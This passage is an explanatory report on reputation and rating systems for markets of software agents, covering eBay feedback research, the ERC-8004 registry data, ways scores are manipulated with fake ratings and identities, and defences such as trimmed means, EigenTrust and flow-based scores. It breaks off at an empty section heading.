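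| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus a one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a net score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in efficiency over open ratings | – | 16% | 27% |

Efficiency here means the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved, which was 47% with open ratings. Only the 27% improvement was statistically significant. Both changes made buyers more critical of mediocre goods, but the blind system also discouraged people from rating. Under the blind system, a cheating seller can also delay a bad rating by not rating the buyer, and cheat others in the meantime, though the experiment did not test this.

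eBay chose the one-sided addition and introduced it in 2007. Buyers could rate four aspects of a sale from 1 to 5, and sellers saw only averages. Buyers clearly understood the difference. Among those whose hidden ratings averaged about 1, some 15% still rated the seller positively in public. Sellers answered these buyers with a negative rating 0.4% of the time, compared with 47% when the public rating was negative too.

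In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein and colleagues found that sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers' ratings. Some improvement among the worst-rated sellers would be expected even without the change, because a very bad score is usually partly bad luck.

Agents that hire one another often act as both buyer and seller, so their operators have the same reason to fear retaliation as eBay's part-time sellers did. ERC-8004 publishes each rating immediately under the client's address. If the client is a registered agent, the agent it criticised can rate it in return. Publishing only averages would reduce this risk, and a market with many small sales would quickly have enough ratings to average. But it would also make complaints harder to rebut, because an agent couldn't tell who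 had complained or about which job.

### Counting silence

If unhappy buyers tend not to leave ratings, the number of missing ratings is evidence about a seller. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) describes this bias as a reason ratings are a poor guide to the average buyer's experience. Negative ratings take effort to leave, and at least one seller has sued over one.

Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* explains a correction proposed by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis. eBay's "percent positive" divides a seller's positive ratings by the number of rated transactions. Their "effective percent positive" divides the positive ratings by the number of all transactions, so a missing rating lowers the result as much as a negative one does.

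Take two sellers with 100 sales each:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 80 | 50 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 0 |
| No rating | 19 | 50 |
| Percent positive | 98.8% | 100% |
| Effective percent positive | 80% | 50% |

The usual measure ranks B first, while the corrected one puts A well ahead. This matters because the usual measure hardly distinguishes eBay sellers. Nosko and Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%.

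Some buyers never rate anyone, so counting silence against sellers would make those who happen to attract such buyers look bad. It makes sense to compare sellers only with others who sell similar things to similar buyers, or to count a buyer's silence only if that buyer usually leaves ratings.

Correcting scores for unrated sales could go badly wrong in agent markets. Many software buyers may have no rating function, so their silence wouldn't indicate dissatisfaction. A competitor could also make hundreds of one-cent purchases from an agent and leave them unrated to lower its score. The correction also requires a count of genuine sales, which ERC-8004 doesn't record.

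### Why ratings drift upward

On Uber and Lyft, anything below five stars counts as a bad rating. Ratings can become this inflated even if no one retaliates and service never improves.

If the average rating in a ride-hailing market is 4.0, a passenger who thinks a ride was merely fine can give four stars without harming the driver. But if some passengers dislike criticising anyone and give five instead, the average rises, say to 4.5. Four stars is now below average and may mean less work for the driver. More passengers therefore give five stars for a ride that was just fine, which raises the average again and makes four stars more harmful. The process slows only when almost everyone gives the top rating.

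After ratings inflate, a single four-star rating can do as much damage as a two-star rating did before, so one fussy passenger can unfairly hurt an honest driver. Old and new records also stop being comparable, because an average of 4.5 may have been excellent in an earlier year but poor now.

Rising average ratings don't prove that buyers have become more lenient, since bad sellers may have left or improved. A market can check by collecting private ratings that have no effect on the seller. If public ratings rise while private ones don't, leniency is probably the cause. A market can also ask buyers for facts, such as whether the file arrived on time and passed a stated test. Buyers can still lie about these, but their answers depend less on what counts as a normal rating.

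### Paying for honest reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying raters in a way that rewards honesty, even if nobody can check whether a rating is true. Under this method, called *peer prediction*, the platform treats each rating as a forecast of what another buyer will report about the same seller, and pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast was.

Suppose 80% of agents are reliable and satisfy 90% of their buyers, while the rest satisfy 40%. A satisfied buyer has some evidence that the agent is reliable. That buyer should estimate an 85% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, compared with 60% for a dissatisfied buyer's estimate.

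Paying raters simply for agreeing with the next one would fail here. Even a dissatisfied buyer expects the next one to be satisfied, and would therefore lie in order to match. The platform instead converts a report of "satisfied" into a forecast of 0.85 and "dissatisfied" into 0.60. It pays

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

cents, where the outcome is 1 if the next buyer reports being satisfied and 0 otherwise.

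| Report | Pay if the next report is "satisfied" | Pay if the next report is "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.84 | 0.64 |

A dissatisfied buyer can expect 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 cents for telling the truth and about 0.70 cents for lying. A satisfied buyer can expect 0.87 cents for telling the truth and 0.81 cents for lying. Both therefore do better by being honest, provided that the next buyer is honest too.

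However, if all buyers always report "satisfied", each earns 0.98 cents every time, compared with an average of 0.85 cents when everyone is honest. Buyers don't need to agree on this beforehand, because once each expects the others to report "satisfied", doing the same is most profitable. The ratings then carry no information.

The incentive is also weak. Honesty earns only about 0.06 cents more than lying, so a seller could buy a false rating for a tenth of a cent. The platform could multiply the payments to strengthen the incentive and recover the average cost through a fixed fee, but larger payments also make collusion more profitable. Bolton and colleagues point out that the scheme does not address retaliation either. The platform also has to know roughly how many agents are reliable and how often reliable and unreliable agents each satisfy their buyers, which is hard to learn in a new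 market.

### When the rater is software

An operator can program a buying agent to report every purchase, which would remove much of the missing feedback that distorts eBay's ratings. Software can also easily record many common complaints. In the 1999 data, the most frequent reasons for a negative rating were that the item never arrived or that the seller backed out of the sale. An agent can log a missing delivery without forming an opinion. Another common complaint, that goods didn't match their description, takes judgement to assess. Software can confirm that a dataset has the promised number of rows much more easily than it can confirm that the entries are true.

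A useful record should therefore show how the rater reached its verdict. Chishti and colleagues propose storing each check as an "evidence event" that lists the agent, the task, the method, the outcome, the time and the strength of the method. In their example, a scan of the program's code is weaker evidence than running tests on it, and a hostile review by an expert is stronger than both. Each event also has a field for later disputes or reversals. The score for a type of work would give more weight to stronger and more recent checks. They report no experiment testing this design, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure a method's strength.

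Even complete reporting can be dishonest. The buyer's operator decides what its agent sends, and an operator that also sells to the agent it is rating has a reason to be lenient. Language models may also be lenient, much as eBay users were out of courtesy, given the tendency Reid and colleagues describe to weigh praise more heavily than criticism.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose ten buyers check the same sound dataset, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that six or more reject it is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10, and a single error appears as ten separate complaints against the seller.

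Partial overlap is bad enough. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is only as reliable as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand ratings are worth about two. The shared errors can also work in the seller's favour, if the model overlooks a certain kind of flaw and an operator learns to produce work with exactly that flaw.

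Peer prediction doesn't help here, because it rewards raters for agreeing even when they are all wrong. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning checkers at random, cross-checking important work independently and tracking each checker's reliability. Random assignment makes it harder for a seller to collude with a checker, but shared errors remain if most of the available checkers run on one model. A market could look for these errors by giving raters some jobs whose quality it already knows and comparing the mistakes of raters built on different models.

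## Averaging ratings: what the ERC-8004 agent registry shows

The simplest way to turn buyers' reports into a score is to average them, and ERC-8004's reputation registry has a built-in function for this. The reader chooses which raters to count and can also filter by tag, and the function returns the mean of the matching entries. Xiong and colleagues collected the registry's entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Their large dataset shows what happens to averages when almost anyone can submit a rating.

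### The registry in May 2026

The three blockchains are Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Together they had 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
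| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and 49,187 of them use the same stock description of a trading agent. Even a declared service may not work. Agents with nothing to sell were still rated. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so a buyer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

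Hardly any raters attach the optional proof of payment or a task number. One entry, shown in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 points with a comment that praises standardised agent interactions but mentions no service. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of the raters on Base had ever sent the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid from a different account, but most of them probably bought nothing.

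If the scores measured quality, an agent rated on two blockchains should score about equally well on both. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because raters on the two chains often measured different things. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers Ethereum up to 9 June, found that more active agents had better reputations, but it attributes this to their having more opportunities to receive feedback.

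### Values on different scales

An earlier draft of Ethereum's standard limited scores to between 0 and 100. HODL FM reported that the developers removed this limit before launch, allowing negative values and values above 100, so that entries could also record data such as uptime, downvotes and revenue.

The change made the registry more useful as a store of facts, but it made a plain average meaningless. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both stored as 560, though a high number is bad for response time and good for revenue. Some raters also store "yes" as 1, so an agent with one "yes" and one rating of 95 would average 48.

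Readers can avoid some of this by averaging only entries with the same tag, but Xiong and colleagues found that raters use different scales even under one tag. Among 19 entries tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4, which is good out of five but very poor out of 100, while a quarter were 86 or higher.

### How little it takes to move a mean

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and someone wants to move the mean to a target τ. If values have no limit, a single rating is enough. Its value has to be

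(n + 1)τ − nm.

Suppose an agent has 50 ratings, and buyers trust agents with a mean rating of at least 90. If the agent's mean is 85, a single rating of 340 (51 × 90 − 50 × 85) raises it to 90. If its mean is 95, a single rating of −160 lowers it to 90, and any lower rating puts it below the threshold.

More honest ratings offer little protection, because an attacker can choose a bigger number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, but the highest was about 5,000 and nearly all recorded revenue. These look like ordinary uses of the field, but they would still distort a plain mean, as an attack would.

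Limiting every value to between 0 and 100 prevents this attack, and the attacker then needs several ratings. Lifting the mean to τ takes at least

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings. For the agent at 85, that is 50 × 5/10 = 25. Pushing a mean below τ takes more than

n(m − τ)/τ

zeros. For the agent at 95, that is 50 × 5/90, or about 2.8, so three zeros are enough and leave it at 89.6.

Pushing an agent below the threshold is much easier than lifting it above because the threshold is near the top of the scale. A zero is 90 points below the threshold and a perfect rating is only 10 points above it, so each zero cancels nine perfect ratings. A strict threshold therefore makes bad-mouthing cheap. At Base's prices, the 25 perfect ratings cost about 7 cents and the three zeros less than one cent.

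Most real agents' scores are even easier to move, because agents average two to seven ratings each, depending on the blockchain. Among ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and that 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

The standard's designers did not expect anyone to rely on unfiltered averages. A contributor to Ethereum's discussion thread explained that people would always combine entries, and could filter or weight them by the rater's reputation. But Xiong and colleagues note that the systems for rating the raters do not exist yet. A separate specification, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, uses an agent's average ERC-8004 rating and its number of ratings as a signal. A developer guide to Ethereum's standard contains sample code that gives 70% of the weight to ten ratings. If those are the latest ten,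 one rating of zero lowers an agent's score from 95 to about 88.

### Medians and trimmed means

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. The table shows how many false ratings an attacker needs under each rule, assuming the agent's 50 existing ratings are equal.

| Rule | To lift an agent from 85 to 90 | To drop an agent from 95 to below 90 |
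|---|---|---|
| Mean, no limit on values | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, values from 0 to 100 | 25 | 3 |
| Sample code, 70% of weight on the latest ten | 5 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 27 | 5 |
| Median | 50 | 50 |

The median is hard to manipulate because an attacker has to post as many ratings as everyone else combined. But a minority of ratings can't outweigh the rest even when they are honest, and the victims of a cheating agent are usually a minority. In the example market, an honest agent fails 2% of its tasks and a cheating one fails 10%. If buyers give 100 for a success and 0 for a failure, the means are 98 and 90, but both medians are 100.

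Trimming 5% off each end is a compromise that removes all of the honest agent's failures but only about half of the cheating agent's, leaving the cheating agent with a score of 94. Trimming 10% would hide the cheating completely. A market's operator therefore needs to know roughly how common false ratings are and how often a cheating agent fails before choosing how much to trim. Where misconduct is rare but costly, it may be better to record proven cases separately than to rely on an average to reveal them.

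None of these rules helps an agent with a single rating, because its mean, trimmed mean and median all equal that rating. One solution is *shrinkage*, which pulls scores based on little evidence towards a typical value. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) uses a form of shrinkage in Cairn, a platform where agents rate data sources and tools. It tests the scoring in simulations that include lying and collusion.

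In a simple version, the market adds ten imaginary ratings of 70 to every agent's average. One perfect rating then gives a new agent a score of 73 instead of 100, and reaching 90 takes 20 perfect ratings, which still cost only about 5 cents on Base. Shrinkage is also a form of newcomer dues, because honest beginners need the same 20 ratings.

### Counting each rater once

Xiong and colleagues found that one rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Limiting each rater to one vote per agent would stop this, but it would also give a regular customer no more say than someone who bought once. Since anyone can open more accounts, the limit has to apply to whoever controls them.

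Xiong and colleagues looked for accounts with a common controller by tracing their funding, since a new account needs some currency to pay transaction fees. They looked up who first sent currency to each rater, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to the original source. They treated raters with the same source as a suspected Sybil group and also combined groups across blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
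|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base.

Judging by their behaviour, some groups of accounts were almost certainly each run by one operator. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts. Each rated ten agents 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

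In other cases, raters seem likely to be under common control but unlikely to be dishonest. A group of 20 raters wrote 21,863 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, about three-quarters of the total there, and nearly three-quarters of the group's ratings were 70. An operator promoting its own agents would be unlikely to choose that score. The group could be an automated testing service that uses several accounts. If so, its ratings should count as one opinion, but there would be no reason to delete them.

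Shared funding doesn't prove common control either. Thousands of unrelated people withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange, which makes the exchange's account their common funding source. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges and report no false-positive rate. Tracing the funding back to its origin makes the problem worse, because one shared source far back is enough to merge unrelated groups.

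Platforms that set up accounts for their customers could cause the same error. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also gave each customer a little currency for fees, the method would flag all of them as one group. The earlier draft of Ethereum's standard encouraged applications to pay the fees for people who leave feedback.

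It is hard to tell customers from fakes even among the few ratings that cite payments. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that claiming a payment means little because nobody checks the claim. But 669 of these ratings cited a payment code that led to a real transaction, and all but one of those payments went through the same escrow service. Operators may have been paying their own agents, or the method may have flagged genuine customers who had joined through one platform.

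Dishonest operators can also avoid detection. They could fund each account with a separate withdrawal from a large exchange. A filter that ignores exchanges would miss these accounts, while including exchanges would flag their honest customers too. The operator with 80 accounts on Base had funded them through a smart contract, so the basic rule would not have linked them. Xiong and colleagues had to trace who was behind the contract.

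Because the error rates are unknown, limiting a suspected group's influence seems safer than deleting its ratings. Deletion would leave 86.8% of rated agents on Base without a score, including any honest agents whose customers share a funding source. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each funder or group, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every account in the owner's group. A cap would still hurt an honest agent if the method mistook its 500 customers for one, but the agent would keep some of its record.

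### Requiring proof of a transaction

Another fix is to accept a rating only from someone who has paid the agent. Such payments are common enough, since x402 had handled about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the payment went to the agent's registered wallet before the rating appeared. The registry would also have to count each payment toward only one rating, or a single purchase could support any number of them.

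The check would currently reject nearly all the real payments that raters cite, because the money went to the escrow service instead of the agent's wallet. The escrow service later paid the sellers at addresses that didn't match any wallet registered under ERC-8004. Several agents can also share one wallet, which makes it unclear whom a buyer paid. Raters could instead cite the escrow service's job number, which identifies both the buyer and the address where the seller is paid, but agents would have to register their payout addresses too.

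Proof of payment protects against bad-mouthing better than against self-promotion. A competitor has to buy from the victim three times to post three ratings of zero. That costs 3 cents plus fees if the victim sells one-cent data, but $300 plus fees if it sells $100 audits, and the victim keeps the money. An operator who buys from its own agent 25 times gets the money back and loses only the fees. Such purchases would be easy to hide among the many fictitious and internal payments that Ling and colleagues found.

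The rule also prevents some genuine users from leaving ratings, such as those who use free services or pay by card. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest that if mandatory proof is impractical at first, the registry could count ratings with and without evidence separately and let readers decide how to weigh them.

### Making influence expensive

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a false rating with the money that agents earn. Among agents on Base with at least one payment traceable to them, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the $0.0027 cost of posting a rating. This ratio is only a rough guide to the profit from an attack, because an attacker's gain is the extra business that a better score brings. They did not test whether manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money.

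They recommend that the cost of changing a score should rise with the value that depends on it. A rater could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. But disputes over one-cent purchases aren't worth settling. Honest buyers would also have to risk money to help strangers, so many would probably stop rating.

The alternative is to weight each rating by how much the rater has paid. This makes it expensive to damage the score of an agent that sells costly work, since the attacker has to buy a lot of it. But an operator can send large sums to its own agent as easily as small ones, so the rule does little against self-promotion unless the market can recognise linked accounts. It also gives a few large customers most of the influence. If one of them wrongly rejects a delivery, the agent's score may fall further than under a simple average.

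### Developments since the study

More recent counts come from a commercial tracker that covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so the totals aren't directly comparable. In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* listed about 2.36 million registrations and 912,753 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them. When ASPERN tried to reach 2,520 computers that host agents, 369 answered successfully.

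Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater. ASPERN's *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital* reported a share of 81% in an earlier count, when 93,000 agents had ratings. Most of the growth has therefore been in agents with a single rater. Medians and caps can't help with these agents because there is no other rater's opinion to compare against.

In October, *AgentValve* still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard. Other agent standards have appeared, but they deal with different problems. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines security checks on the agents themselves, such as their code and wallets, but not on the people who rate them. Two drafts from October cover group decisions and ways to find agents, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026).

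In the meantime, individual developers have made their own fixes. Xiong and colleagues mention a modified version of the registry that limits values to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa that ignores the raw mean and calculates its own score. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a fixed format for ratings and keeps a list of trusted raters. Ratings that don't follow the format may be capped or ignored, or may push the rated agent into the lowest tier. Demoting the agent is risky because it can't control how strangers format their ratings, and a competitor could post a badly formatted one on purpose.

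## Weighting raters by trust: EigenTrust and defences against fake identities

A list of trusted raters covers only the agents those raters have dealt with. A market can cover more agents by also using ratings from participants those raters trust, then from participants trusted by that second group, and so on. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) shows how to do this for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were then spreading fake files.

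### How EigenTrust works

Each participant i starts from its own experience. Its local trust in another participant j is

s_ij = satisfactory dealings − unsatisfactory dealings.

If these numbers went straight into a score, a cheat could claim a million good dealings with an accomplice. EigenTrust therefore sets negative values to zero and divides each value by the participant's total, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to give out:

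c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

If a participant trusts nobody, its unit goes to a few *pre-trusted* participants, for example the people who built the network.

The next step weights each rater's opinion by the rater's own score. This is circular, because everyone's score depends on everyone else's. The algorithm gets around that by giving all the trust to the pre-trusted participants at first and then repeating

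new t_j = (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

until the scores stop changing. Here t_j is the score of participant j, p_j is j's share of the pre-trusted group (zero for everyone else), and a is a constant between 0 and 1. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

An agent's score is the share of time a hypothetical visitor would spend with it while moving through the market by recommendation. At each stop, the visitor usually goes on to a participant that the current host trusts, but with probability a, the visitor returns to a pre-trusted participant instead.

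### Four agents and a colluding pair

An example market has four honest agents, A to D, in which A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2. A's good dealings outnumber its bad ones by three with B and by one with C, so A gives B three-quarters of its trust and C a quarter. B splits its trust equally between A and C, C splits its trust between A and D, and D gives all its trust to A.

All the trust starts at A. After one round A has 0.2, B has 0.6 and C has 0.2. After two rounds the scores are 0.52, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.08, and they eventually settle at the values in the first column below.

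Then one operator adds two agents, X and Y, which give all their trust to each other.

| Agent | Before the pair joins | Pair has no honest customers | Same, but with no pre-trusted agent | X has done one good job for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| X | – | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
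| Y | – | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

When the visitor starts at A, X and Y get no trust, because no chain of trust leads from A to either of them. If the visitor restarts at a random agent instead (third column), every new name gets some trust, and X and Y both outrank the honest agent D.

In the last column, X does one satisfactory job for D, which now splits its trust between A and X. That job is enough for X to outscore D, and Y scores nearly as high as D without ever having served an honest customer. A visitor who reaches X moves back and forth between X and Y until the next restart, making five stops on average when a is 0.2. A closed group can therefore collect up to 1/a times the trust that enters it. If X had worked alone and trusted nobody, it would have scored only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the pair. Raising a to 0.5 would cut the multiplier from five to two, but honest agents several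 steps away from A would also score much less.

### What happens to bad ratings

Setting negative trust to zero makes bad-mouthing much harder than it is when ratings are averaged. If D reports a thousand failures by B, B's score doesn't change, because D already gave B no trust. A hostile rater can only withdraw its own support.

Mistakes by a well-trusted rater, however, can greatly lower an agent's score. All of B's score comes from A, so if A wrongly rejects one piece of B's work, B's score falls from 0.27 to 0.24. After three such mistakes, it is zero.

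The drawback, which Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scores don't distinguish an agent with a bad record from one with no record. An agent that has cheated fifty customers looks like a newcomer. It therefore has no reason to whitewash its record by taking a new name, but only because its score already leaves out the misconduct.

Subtracting bad dealings from good ones also lets an agent make up for poor quality with volume. In the example market, an honest agent fails one of its 50 tasks, for a net total of 48. A cheating agent that fails 10% of the time reaches the same total with 60 tasks.

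The scores are also relative, so two agents with the same score may both be excellent or both be mediocre. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) describes a variant that uses all of the feedback and produces absolute values. In its tests, fake identities made attacks on the variant more effective, and giving ratings less weight reduced the problem. Doing so also reduces the effect of honest ratings.

### Simulated attacks

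Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated file-sharing networks of roughly 60 to 200 users. Honest users mistakenly sent a bad file 5% of the time. Malicious users had good connections and answered many requests.

| Attack | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|
| Malicious users act alone and always send bad files | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| They also give one another high trust | About 10% are bad, compared with 87% without scores when 40% of users are malicious |
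| They send some good files as camouflage | Up to 28% are bad; the worst case is half good files and half bad |
| "Spies" send only good files and pass their trust to accomplices who send bad ones | 5,000 bad downloads cost the group about 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 using camouflage |

The spies exploit EigenTrust's basic assumption that participants who provide good files also rate others honestly. Spies provide only good files, so their scores keep rising. An operator could do the same with one agent that does excellent work and rates the operator's other agents highly.

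Kamvar and colleagues discuss two more attacks without simulating them. In the first, a user who sends one virus among a hundred good files keeps a high score, and they say EigenTrust doesn't address this. The second uses fake identities to exploit a rule that sends 10% of downloads to users with a score of zero, so that newcomers get a chance. An attacker can fill this group with thousands of new names, send a bad file from each and then discard it. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that they are rarely chosen. They suggest making everyone who joins solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, but this is of little use in a market where the participants are software.

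The 10% rule exists because, when users always downloaded from the highest-scoring source, that source's lead kept growing until it served almost every request it could answer. Everyone in this test was honest and a different user came out on top in each run, so early luck seems to have decided the winner. Choosing sources with probability proportional to their scores spread the work much more evenly and kept out bad files equally well. Agent markets could develop the same kind of accidental monopoly if buyers all hire the top-ranked agent.

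### Why a network can't count its members

John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why fake identities are hard to exclude. Participants on an open network know one another only through messages, and one computer can send messages under many names. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to issue identities, these Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

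A network can try to screen out fake identities by asking each identity for something that takes substantial resources to supply, such as the answer to a hard calculation. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a hundred times as much computing power can pass it under a hundred names. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment, or one computer could pass the test for any number of identities in turn. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because once an attacker has enough accepted fakes, those fakes can vouch for more.

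A student's laptop and a company's data centre may both take part in an agent market, so any entry test the laptop can pass will let the data centre create many thousands of identities. A reputation score therefore has to make extra identities useless to their owner, rather than rely on counting identities.

### Why one public score can't resist fakes

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that *symmetric* scores can't be fully resistant to fake identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are, so swapping two participants' labels just swaps their scores. Ordinary averages are symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

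To prove this, suppose agent W outranks an attacker. The attacker creates a fake copy of every participant in the market and makes the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The market now has two identical halves, so a symmetric score must give the fake W the same score as the real W. The attacker therefore owns an identity that ties with an agent that used to be ahead. This attack works against every symmetric score except those that rank everybody equally, which are useless.

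To copy a whole market, an attacker would have to register the agents and post another 122,798 ratings. The ratings would cost only about $330 at the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, and registration would add to that. The attacker may not need a full copy, because according to Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one extra identity.

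EigenTrust with pre-trusted participants isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But it still fails in the example above, where X more than doubled its score by adding Y. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* also disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists fake identities and collusion, and describes fully personal scores as necessary for resisting fakes.

### Scores from one viewer's position

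A personal score measures how much one buyer should trust an agent. Even an attacker who copies the whole market using fake identities can't make that buyer trust the copy.

One such method, PathRank, ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the buyer, with stronger trust counting as a shorter link. Any chain from the buyer to a fake has to enter the attacker's group through an identity that somebody honest trusts. The fakes behind that identity are further from the buyer, so they can't rank above it. The attacker also can't push down an agent that is closer to the buyer than the attacker is, because the shortest chain to that agent doesn't pass through the attacker. Loiseau lists PathRank as resisting fakes in both respects. However, PathRank uses little of the evidence, so an agent with one strong recommendation may rank above an agent with fifty slightly weaker ones.

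*Maximum flow* treats trust as water and each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. An agent's score is the most water that can flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes at once.

Suppose a buyer trusts agent P by 5 units and agent Q by 3, and P trusts Q by 4. P's score is 5. Q receives 3 units directly and 4 through P, so its score is 7. If P then creates a hundred fake identities and claims to trust each by a thousand units, no fake can score more than 5, because any trust that reaches it from the buyer must pass through P. In any network, an identity controlled by an attacker can score at most the total trust that honest participants place directly in the attacker's identities.

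P can still overtake Q by withdrawing its rating of Q or moving it to a fake identity that nobody trusts. Q's score then drops from 7 to 3, while P keeps its 5. Loiseau therefore classes maximum flow as protecting scores but not rankings. An agent that recommends its competitors can raise them above itself in the ranking, so it has a reason to stay silent or lie.

### Many fakes with modest scores

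Limiting each fake's score may not protect a buyer who deals with all of them. In the example, each of P's hundred fakes can score 5. If the buyer will risk 5 units on anyone with that score, the fakes can steal 500 units in total.

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, studied this problem in networks where agents do work for one another and report it to a central server, which can't check the reports. They started with a maximum-flow method that ignores reports from any agent currently asking for work. This stops an agent from lying to improve its own position at that moment, but it can still lie to help others. In their example, an agent that has done 10 units of real work creates three fakes and reports that each has done 10 units of work for it. The fakes then ask for work while their creator does not, so its false reports count.

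They proved that the problem is general. If doing enough work for someone makes that person willing to help everyone you vouch for, however many there are, there is always a way to gain a lot by using fake identities. A weaker form of vouching can prevent the worst attacks, but smaller ones remain possible.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, objected that earlier work hadn't properly defined the effort an attack takes. They divided what all the attacker's fakes gain by the honest work the attacker puts in, and called an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds fakes. Maximum flow fails their test. They showed that the earlier impossibility result no longer holds under their definitions, and proposed conditions under which a score would pass.

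A market can also treat trust as something that gets used up. In a scheme by Resnick and Sami (2009), each participant keeps a trust account for every other participant, and deals with someone only if the balance covers the possible loss from a bad deal. If P's fakes all had to draw on the same 5 units, the first theft would leave nothing for the others. Resnick and Sami show that some friction is unavoidable once trust can pass through intermediaries.

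*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each dishonest user can do, with a guarantee that covers every group of honest users at once. Because the limit is per user, an attacker with a thousand identities may be able to do a thousand times as much damage. The guarantee is therefore much more useful if identities are hard to obtain.

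### Anduin: trust from payments

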